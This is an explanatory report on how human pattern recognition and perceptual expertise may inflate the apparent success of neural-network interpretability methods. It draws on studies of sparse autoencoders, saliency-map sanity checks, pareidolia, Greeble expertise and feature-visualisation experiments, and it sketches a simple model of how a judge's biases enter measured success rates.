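# Does human perceptual expertise make interpretability methods look better than they are?

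## What does it mean to say that a feature is interpretable?

Interpretability research tries to explain what the internal parts of an artificial neural network respond to and what they contribute to its output. A network takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and converts it layer by layer into long lists of numbers, called activations. It computes its answer from the last list. An image classifier gives a label, while a language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The rules that connect these lists come from training, which adjusts millions or billions of weights until the answers improve. Because no programmer wrote those rules, anyone who wants to know how the finished network works has to reconstruct them.

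The reconstruction has practical uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic now prioritises near-term safety work, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model never puts into words. For that purpose, a reading of the model's internals must be correct, not just look correct.

A unit is any single internal quantity that somebody tries to interpret. It may be a neuron, which is one entry in one of the lists, or a channel, which in an image network is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. It may also be a direction. If a layer has 512 neurons, its state at any moment is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space combines the neurons in fixed proportions. A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to, such as a curve in an image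 or Arabic script in a text. Researchers also use "feature" to mean the direction that represents the property.

### From neurons to directions and partly back

The simplest hope was that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing, and some do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of curve detectors in image networks, but add that such clean cases seem rare in large language models. Many neurons look polysemantic, meaning that they appear to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

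The standard explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the pigeonhole argument that when features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have a neuron to themselves. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere a little, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference seldom does harm if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important and left out the rest. When each was absent from 90% of inputs,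 it represented all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

If features lie along directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features out of many. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction and each f is a strength, zero or positive. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the strengths, so that most of them are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and studied one set of 4,096 features closely. One of these features was active mainly on Arabic script. Among the neurons themselves, only one had any Arabic in its top twenty examples, and it had a single passage. Nothing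 in the training objective refers to human concepts, so whether a person can name what comes out is a separate matter.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further in challenging the case against neurons. It estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activity taken separately) in one language model have one main job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied that the number of neurons a model needs per token rises with its size, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest.

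Cammarata qualifies the 90% figure by saying that it depends on what one counts as "one thing". A neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who misses the connection would count two or three jobs instead of one, so whether a neuron seems "polysemantic" depends partly on the observer. But training can also favour neurons that really do mix features, and no amount of insight would make those features one concept. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with four equally common features and a single on/off neuron, in which prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron marks one feature and about 0.7 if it marks two.

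### The usual routine on an invented unit

Suppose a researcher runs a language model on a few million sentences and records how active one unit, number 212, is on each. The twenty sentences with the highest activity are the unit's top-activating examples. They include sentences about dockworkers closing the port of Rotterdam, a damaged trawler returning to port, and a government opening a new port on the Kenyan coast. The researcher looks for what the sentences share and writes the description "harbours and shipping". The researcher then tests the description on new sentences, some about harbours and some about other things. The unit is active on nearly all of the harbour sentences and almost none of the others.

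Suppose unit 212 actually responds to the word "port" in any sense. It is active on "USB port" and "a glass of port", but not on "the yacht lay in the marina". The researcher's description is then wrong, even though they followed every step.

Collecting the examples is the most mechanical step, but the results depend on which sentences somebody chose to search. In shipping news, for example, "port" nearly always means a harbour. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documents a neuron whose top sentences suggested song titles in one dataset and historical events in another. The results also depend on the choice to look only at the examples that activate a feature most strongly. When the Arabic feature described by Bricken and colleagues was highly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were.

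Recognition matters most when a reader looks for what the examples have in common. Any twenty sentences share many properties, including spelling, length, grammar and which words are likely to come next. A fluent reader notices the meaning first and may never notice the rest. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection can act as a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they already had in mind. The opposite error is just as possible, because if the examples share a property for which the reader has no concept, the reader sees no pattern and concludes that the unit is uninterpretable.

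The reader also decides how broad the description should be, and usually what to test it on. Someone who thinks a feature represents harbours writes test sentences about harbours, most of which will contain the word "port", and doesn't think to test sentences about port wine.

Language models now write most descriptions, because an SAE can have far more features than anyone could read through. These descriptions still depend indirectly on human recognition, since the models learned their concepts from human writing. For image networks, researchers often add a feature visualisation, a synthetic image optimised to make the unit as active as possible, but somebody still has to recognise what it shows. Recent work that returns to studying neurons also relies on recognition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, pick neurons using their top-activating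 passages, automated descriptions and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output.

Real models contain features like Unit 212. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined SAE features of the open model Llama 3.1. One feature, with the automated description "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff" and therefore on "coffin". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on a photographer's exposure settings. The study also found features that tracked a concept well. A different coffee feature was active on coffee terms in German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences graded by how closely they concerned coffee. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that the routine can fail in this way, but not how often.

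An interpretation of a feature can be tested without relying on a person's eye for patterns. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues scored every token by a formula based on the character ranges that Arabic script occupies. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. But they chose features that were easy to check, and they note that they could not easily write such a formula for, say, text about fantasy games. Someone also had to think of Arabic script before writing the formula.

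### Plausibility and faithfulness

"Harbours and shipping" is a convincing description of unit 212, but it explains the unit poorly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the standard terms "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is an imaginary system that highlights the words supposedly behind a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights indicate that the answer is right, but the highlights do not show how the model reached that answer. Good results with users therefore do not establish that an explanation is true.

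Faithfulness without plausibility is probably more common. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, imagines a researcher who approximates a complicated model with a decision tree forty levels deep. The tree may match the model closely, but no one can follow it, so the researcher cuts it to ten levels, which makes it more persuasive but less faithful to the model.

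Herman calls explanations "descriptive" if they match the model as closely as possible, and "persuasive" if they give up some of that match to suit the user. People understand and trust a model more readily when it fits their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, a test on users can favour an explanation that is consistent with their mistake. The effect may compound across a field, because methods that score well get published and copied, whether or not anyone knows why they scored well. This argument comes from a position paper that reports no experiments.

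Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinion of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems correct about ratings of quality, but it applies much less to experiments whose outcome a person only reads off, such as whether the output changes when someone switches a unit off. They also want faithfulness measured by degrees, since every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find an input on which it fails. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody observes a model's reasoning directly and the available substitutes rest on different assumptions.

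### Naming, predicting and stating a role

Calling a unit interpretable can mean that a person can name it, that a person can predict its activity, or that the name describes its role in the computation. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Naming a feature requires only a plausible description, which is easy to give for unit 212. Naming can succeed even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) often obtained similar scores for descriptions of features from trained language models and from models with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares results of this kind to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in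 a dead fish.

Prediction is harder, because a description has to specify both where the unit will be active and where it will not. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, using only the roughly 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself scored as well explained. Precision was 0.64, so the neuron was inactive on about a third of the strings where the description implied activity. Recall was 0.50, so the description missed half of the strings on which the neuron was active.

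Methods have improved since. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons before describing them, and a judge model could then tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy contrast, and "harbours and shipping" would also do well on it because few random passages mention any kind of port. In a more demanding test, they removed a neuron and substituted the activity predicted from its description for each token, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.

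The role of a unit is what the rest of the network does with it, and a description of its inputs can miss this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) presents a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about a password cracker called John the Ripper, and questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description, based on the inputs that activate the neuron, omits the name. The neuron therefore looks like a mixture of hacking and scripture when judged by its inputs, even though it has one simple effect on the output.

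A unit can also track a concept that the network never uses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found no evidence that the neurons it tested had a causal role in processing the concepts in their descriptions. SAE features could have the same problem, because an SAE learns only from activations and may pick up patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues therefore deleted the Arabic feature while the model was running, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. This is evidence that the model uses the feature, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding the feature's description convincing.

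Most claims that a feature is interpretable rest on naming, some on prediction, and fewer on role. People name a feature using the concepts and expectations they bring to the evidence, which this report calls the human prior. They also use perceptual expertise, which is fast, trained recognition of a familiar class of things, such as faces or words. Both are useful, since without them nobody would have guessed "Arabic script". But they also produce inflation, which is the part of an interpretability score that comes from the judge's skill at finding patterns rather than from a correct account of the unit.

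The difficulty also affects how we define a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as the human-understandable concepts in the input. They decided against it because a model that predicts how proteins fold, such as AlphaFold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. That structure would not count as a feature under this definition, so a survey would find every feature interpretable despite having left it out. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably use a neuron to represent, though they admit that this is slightly circular. This definition allows for features nobody can name, so we can ask how much of the reported success of interpretability depends on the judge already having the right concepts.

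## How can familiarity make an explanation look better than it is?

Familiarity can raise an interpretability score in three ways. The judge may see a pattern in noise, or may mistake part of a pattern for a whole concept. Researchers may also choose to study the kinds of data and the units in which patterns are easiest to recognise. But familiarity can also lower the score, because a judge will probably overlook a real structure that they have no concept for. All of these errors can occur in a single experiment, and they can cancel out, so that the success rate looks about right even though many of the individual descriptions are wrong.

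### Faces and letters in noise

Pareidolia is perceiving a familiar form, most often a face, in something that doesn't contain one, like a cloud or a coffee stain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, showed people images of pure noise after leading them to believe that half contained a face. The participants reported a face 34% of the time, and letters 38% of the time when they were expecting letters instead. People may be born with some readiness to see faces, but everyone has to learn to read, so a learned skill can evidently produce the same illusion.

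Liu and colleagues used the responses to compute a "classification image", which shows how the noise that people called a face differed from the noise that they didn't. The image looked like a face, so the participants were picking up slight, accidental resemblances rather than just guessing. Such resemblances are more troublesome for interpretability than guessing would be, because a judge who has found one can point to it as evidence.

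*No common factor for illusory percepts* (Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual explanation, which is that perception combines the input with an expectation, and the expectation dominates when the input is weak or ambiguous. Suppose a certain smudge is twice as likely to occur in an image with a face as in one without. Someone who expects half of the images to contain a face should then put the chance of a face at 67%, while someone who expects a face in one image out of a hundred should put it at 2%. A researcher who has just read through thirty clear features is in a similar position to the first person when the thirty-first is unclear, because they expect to find a meaning in it.

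How often people report faces in noise varies a great deal. Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020), in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, cite one experiment in which the rates for 16 people ranged from about 8% to more than 50%. In another, the average was 39% after excluding nearly a quarter of the 229 participants, who had seen almost no faces. Including them would lower the average to about 30%. Salge and colleagues also ran the task with two sets of instructions. In one, they told participants that about half of the images would contain a face. In the other, they told participants to report a face only if they thought they had really seen one. Participants seemed to report fewer faces with the second set, though the evidence for a difference was weak.

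For *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected five thousand web images of objects in which people see faces. A leading face detector, trained on photographs of people, missed most of them. Its average precision, which combines how many faces it finds with how many of its detections are right, stayed below 10%. Further training on animal faces raised the score to 15–17%, depending on the version of the detector, and training on the illusory faces themselves raised it to 27–34%. The detector's training therefore affected which faces it found, and people's past experience presumably affects which faces they see.

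Hamilton and colleagues then asked people to count the faces in noise images of graded complexity. People reported the most faces at medium complexity. A simple model predicts this. Suppose a face requires four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region of the image, and that features of each kind turn up at random, λ times per region on average. A region looks right if it contains exactly one feature of the right kind, which has probability λe^(−λ), and none of the three wrong kinds, which has probability e^(−3λ). Multiplying over the four regions gives

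P(face) = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

This is zero for a blank image and nearly zero for a crowded one. It peaks at λ = 1/4, where each region contains an average of one feature, counting all kinds. A judge's rate of false alarms is therefore not fixed and can't be carried over from one kind of evidence to another.

### Expertise and partial patterns

People who know a class of objects well tend to see each object as a whole. Much of the evidence that adults can learn to do this comes from studies of Greebles, artificial objects that psychologists designed to vary roughly as faces do. *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training* describes Greebles as having a vertical central part with four parts protruding from it, and as coming in two "genders" and five "families".

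*Becoming a "Greeble" Expert* (Gauthier and Tarr, 1997) compared novices with people trained on Greebles. Both groups recognised a part more easily within the arrangement they had studied than on its own. But rearranging the parts made the trained people slower at recognising a part, though only when the Greeble was upright. They had apparently stopped seeing the part separately from its surroundings. In a related finding, Brown University (2004) reported that after training, seeing a Greeble together with a face weakened the electrical response over the brain area that processes faces. Before training, the Greeble had made no difference.

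Experts outside the laboratory show similar effects. According to *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*, car experts find it hard to judge one half of a car while ignoring the other, and turning an image upside down disrupts dog-show judges and radiologists more than it disrupts novices.

The Greeble findings are contested. In *Does extensive training at individuating novel objects in adulthood lead to visual expertise?*, Lochy, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018) point out that several studies failed to find the same changes. They also point out that people with severe face-recognition deficits learn Greebles as well as other people do, perhaps by relying on one distinctive part. In their own experiment, 30 people practiced for about 28 hours with new objects that look somewhat like faces one way up and much less so upside down, and half trained with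 each orientation. The brain response to a change of object grew slightly, but only in the group trained on the facelike orientation and only for facelike images. Adults may therefore acquire new expertise mainly by extending the expertise they already have, which matters for whether people could learn to read unfamiliar features.

An expert's habit of seeing wholes could easily distort their description of a unit. For example, a channel in an image network might respond to two dark spots above a horizontal bar. In a collection of ordinary photographs, its top-activating examples would mostly be faces, and almost anyone would call it a face detector. Yet it would also respond to some electrical sockets, and not to faces in profile. This is an extrapolation from the Greeble experiments, in which nobody was describing a neural network, but it fits the supposed coffee feature that was also active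 on "coffin".

### Saliency maps from networks with random weights

The clearest evidence that a familiar shape can pass for an explanation comes from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the answer's score would change if the pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its saliency maps changed.

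In one test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the test on smaller networks. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a smaller network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps cannot reflect any real relationship between images and labels.

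Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation traces the answer back through the network but keeps only positive contributions, and its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods, also failed.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients over progressively stronger versions of the input. The signed values in its map are supposed to separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, but they lost nearly all correlation with the original almost as soon as the network's top layers were given random weights. The map still looked right to a viewer, because in the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was visible even after several blocks of the network had random weights.

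An Integrated Gradients map can resemble the input partly because the method behaves roughly like multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network computes, and only the digit can show up. For a linear model with random weights w, the gradient map is w, which looks like white noise. Integrated Gradients with a blank baseline multiplies w by the input image x, pixel by pixel, which gives a noisy copy of x.

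Edges appear even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nearby filter results are positive. Within a uniform patch, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the gradient does too. This happens even with a random filter. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar holds for deeper networks.

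An edge detector, which involves no neural network, produced maps very similar to those of the methods that failed. Leavitt and Morcos add that edges attract human attention, so a map made of edges tends to match what people think is important in a picture. The outline of the junco is a real pattern, but it comes from the photograph. A viewer who knows that the network answered "junco" sees the bird in the map and concludes that the network relied on the bird.

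*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects in a scene. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new image classifier, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and many maps that give the wrong reasons would also depend on them. Méloux and colleagues call correcting such artefacts "a low bar".

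### Trust in explanations of wrong answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how it affects people who use visual explanations, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Most participants knew little about machine learning. In one task, they saw a photograph of a bird with a model's explanation of its prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The explanations came from GradCAM and BagNet, which produce heatmaps, and from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of the photograph to patches from training images.

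| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

For every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. But the studies had no condition without explanations. The experimenters had hidden the species names, so participants in such a condition would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Without that comparison, the right-hand column mixes the effect of the explanations with a general tendency to agree. The gap between the columns is more informative, since that tendency would raise both equally. The gap is about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet and only 3 for ProtoTree.

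Kim and colleagues also had participants choose the correct answer from four candidates, each shown with an explanation, so participants couldn't simply agree with every explanation. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With GradCAM explanations, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's own answer was right, but 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations therefore barely helped when the model was wrong, which is when users most need a warning.

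In a version with everyday objects, telling participants what the photograph showed made them slightly worse at this task. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who know the name may prefer heatmaps that neatly cover the named object. If so, this is the same mistake as with the junco. Participants rated their understanding of the method slightly lower after learning their scores, which suggests that the explanations had made them overconfident.

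### Choosing what is easy to recognise

Kim and colleagues note that researchers often argue for a method by showing a few examples of its explanations. But a judge can find convincing examples even in units that have no structure. If a judge sees a pattern in 10% of such units, they will name about 50 out of 500, which is more than enough to fill a page of figures. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking whether or not anyone intends it.

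Statisticians call this problem multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights and tested many components of its activations for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Some passed the usual 5% threshold, as about one in twenty would by chance. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove them. People who browse units and keep the good ones rarely make this correction, because they don't count the units they skipped.

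The choice of domain has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues chose bird species because most people cannot tell them apart. With everyday objects and visible labels, participants could have answered from their own knowledge and ignored the explanation. Many well-known demonstrations rely on everyday objects. Leavitt and Morcos mention neurons selective for cat faces and human bodies, and a neuron in a language model that tracks sentiment.

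They argue that this kind of research relies too much on intuition. A vivid picture gives people a feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully, and a recognisable neuron may contribute little to the network's performance. They cite a study in which removing the sentiment neuron hardly affected the network's ability to label sentiment. In their own experiments, they trained image networks to make neurons respond less selectively to particular classes, and this did not generally reduce performance. But the evidence is mixed, because they also cite a study of language networks in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others.

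They propose turning impressions into hypotheses that could be proved false. The claim that feature-selective neurons "are the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to test. A better hypothesis is that removing curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop the more selective the neurons are. They also recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

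Researchers need a source of hypotheses, and Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step". They would also prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one if the two were otherwise equal. This seems right, but testing can only reject or confirm the hypotheses that people propose. If people propose only what they recognise, better testing will remove false descriptions without supplying the missing ones.

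### Structure that the judge has no concept for

Leavitt and Morcos give a mathematical example of how recognition can fail. Most people who know the bell curve picture a hump with most of the probability near the middle. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of the probability of the corresponding distribution lies in a thin shell at a distance from the centre, like a soap bubble. Someone looking for a dense middle would find almost nothing there and might conclude that the data had no structure.

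They also borrow an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A feature visualisation for it might be a plain grey square, because the optimised image can look quite different from the static that activates the neuron. A viewer would probably dismiss the neuron as meaningless, even though "responds to random static" is a short, accurate description of its behaviour.

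Some experimental evidence suggests that networks and people group things differently. ProtoTree reaches its answer by scoring how closely a region of a photograph resembles a stored patch. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the same resemblances, and the ratings barely correlated with the model's scores (0.06). A person who looks at a matched pair and names what the two patches share is therefore likely to name something other than what the model used. This doesn't establish that the model uses features that people cannot see, since its comparisons might be poor.

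Missed structure is harder to notice than an invented pattern, because a false description makes predictions that somebody can check on new inputs. When a judge marks a unit as uninterpretable, there is no prediction to check, so nobody has a particular reason to return to it.

### What a measured success rate contains

Suppose a judge examines every unit in a network and either names it or gives up. Let a be the share of units with structure familiar to the judge, b the share with real but unfamiliar structure, and c the share with no structure, so that a + b + c = 1. Let h, m and f be the chances that the judge gives a name to a unit of each kind. The measured success rate is then

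R = a·h + b·m + c·f

The numbers below are invented, and in every row 70% of the units have real structure.

| Case | a | b | c | h | m | f | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain, generous judge | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar domain, generous judge | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 51% |
| Unfamiliar domain, cautious judge | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 27% |

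The method isolated the same amount of structure in both networks, but a reader who saw only the first and last results might conclude that it works much better on the first. Of the 40.5 percentage points between those results, 16.5 come from the change of domain and 24 from the judge being less ready to offer a name. These two changes would plausibly occur together, since someone looking at protein sequences has fewer familiar shapes to see by accident than someone looking at photographs.

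The first result, 67.5%, is very close to the true share of units with structure only because two errors nearly cancel. The judge names 12% of all units after seeing patterns in noise, and another 8% without understanding their structure. The judge also misses or misidentifies the structure in 22.5% of units, including that 8%. Even the other 47.5% that the judge names may not all be described correctly, because the formula counts a name whether or not it is accurate. For example, "harbours and shipping" would count as a success for a unit that responds to the word "port".

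A randomised control can estimate one of the unknowns, f. If the judge examines units from a network with random weights, without knowing which network they come from, then c is 1 and the measured rate is f. That rate would be 40% for the generous judge and 10% for the cautious one, which would show that the generous judge's names are less reliable.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the random units match the structureless units in the trained network. Judges find more faces in some kinds of noise than in others, and a random language model may pass on patterns from its input text. Méloux and colleagues suggest closer comparisons, such as randomising only some blocks of the network or using a copy from partway through training.

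None of these controls estimates m. The network in the last row of the table has structure in 70% of its units. A network with familiar structure in 20% of its units and no structure in the rest would give the same measurements. The same cautious judge would name 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 27% of its units, and the randomised control would again give 10%. To tell the two networks apart, an experimenter would need units with structure that they know but that is unfamiliar to the judge, and randomising a network cannot produce such units.

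## How well do people understand image features when they are tested?

Naming a unit is easy, so a better test of understanding is whether someone can predict its activity on images they haven't seen. Since 2020, researchers have run several such tests on image networks. People score well when the test images are extreme cases and much worse when they are more ordinary. Even the good scores partly reflect guesses people could have made without learning what activates the unit.

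### How to make an image that activates a unit

Many of these experiments evaluate feature visualisation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from an image of random noise and change it step by step. If f(x) is the unit's activation on an image x, each step moves all the pixels a little along the gradient ∂f/∂x, which is the direction that raises the activation fastest:

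x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. Training a network uses the same calculus, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that this procedure finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change improves. A very different image might activate the unit more.

On its own, gradient ascent produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but rarely occur in photographs. To get something recognisable, researchers add regularisers, which are rules that favour some images over others. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at every step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.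 The strongest kind uses a second network, trained on real photographs, to keep the image realistic. Olah and colleagues warn that this gives the most lifelike images but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the second network.

A good argument for regularisers is that the network learned from photographs, so patterns that never occur in photographs reveal little about how it normally works. But people also chose the regularisers and their settings because the results looked better. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, note that researchers had refined the process to give the best-looking images, mostly on a single network, GoogLeNet. The settings didn't carry over to other networks, and the best values, as judged by the study's first authors, could differ even between two units in the same layer.

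A regulariser can also add content to an image. Olah and colleagues sometimes made several images of a unit at once, with an extra term that pushed the images to differ, and this corrected some misreadings. One unit seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads until the extra images, some without eyes, suggested that it responded mostly to fur texture. It was also active on a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars. But the extra term could also make unrelated things appear in the images, such as eyes. Stray eyes are especially misleading because people readily see faces in noise.

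They also made images for random directions in activation space. These often looked interpretable too, though less often than the images for single neurons. This was an informal randomised control, and it suggests that a recognisable image is fairly weak evidence that a unit is meaningful.

Google Research's 2017 announcement of this work, *Feature Visualization*, said that the researchers could visualise what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the same method to directions that represent concepts, but acknowledges that the images can be hard to interpret.

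### Synthetic images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether reference images help people predict the activity of a channel in GoogLeNet. On each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activity, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would succeed half the time.

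In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and they were more often very confident. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance.

Raw accuracy makes a two-choice task look easier than it is. If a person knows the answer on a fraction k of trials and guesses on the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. By this calculation, 92% accuracy means knowing the answer on 84% of trials, and 82% accuracy means knowing it on 64%.

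A second experiment with 23 people repeated the comparison and found a wider gap, with accuracy of 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. Publications often print a single synthetic image per unit. By the same calculation as before, a reader of such a figure would know the right answer only 28% of the time, even for these extreme cases.

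Borowski and colleagues also compared experts with lay people and found no significant difference. The experts knew about convolutional networks or feature visualisation, but the task requires seeing what photographs have in common, which both groups had practised all their lives. The result therefore doesn't show that perceptual expertise is irrelevant. Testing that would require images that one group could read and the other couldn't, such as X-rays shown to radiologists and lay people.

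In the experiment, participants were slightly more accurate on channels hand-picked for interpretability than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that cherry-picking doesn't make the examples in publications wildly unrepresentative on this task. However, with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Participants often answered correctly even when the researchers couldn't see how. The easy channels seemed to have clear object parts or shapes, while some of the difficult ones had features that matched no human concept. One plausible explanation is that people were matching images by overall resemblance. Someone can see that one photograph looks more like the nine references without knowing which property the channel responds to. The task would then measure the ability to spot resemblance, which is weaker than understanding.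 It would also favour photographs as references, since the test images were photographs from the same extremes. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how networks handle natural images, which is a good reason to prefer photographs but doesn't show what the participants had understood.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Photographs have a weakness as explanations because the things in them often occur together. A unit that responds to feathers will have top-activating examples full of birds, which don't show whether it responds to the feathers or the beaks. Supporters of synthetic images argued that optimisation isolates the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested that argument.

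The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a grey or coloured square. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eye, and not to the whole face, should be able to tell which square reduces the activation more.

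Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. They scored 67% whether the references were synthetic images, photographs, or a mixture, 66% with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and 60% with no references. The study's two first authors also did the task in every condition and scored 62% without references and between 68% and 73% with them, so careless crowd workers don't explain the low scores.

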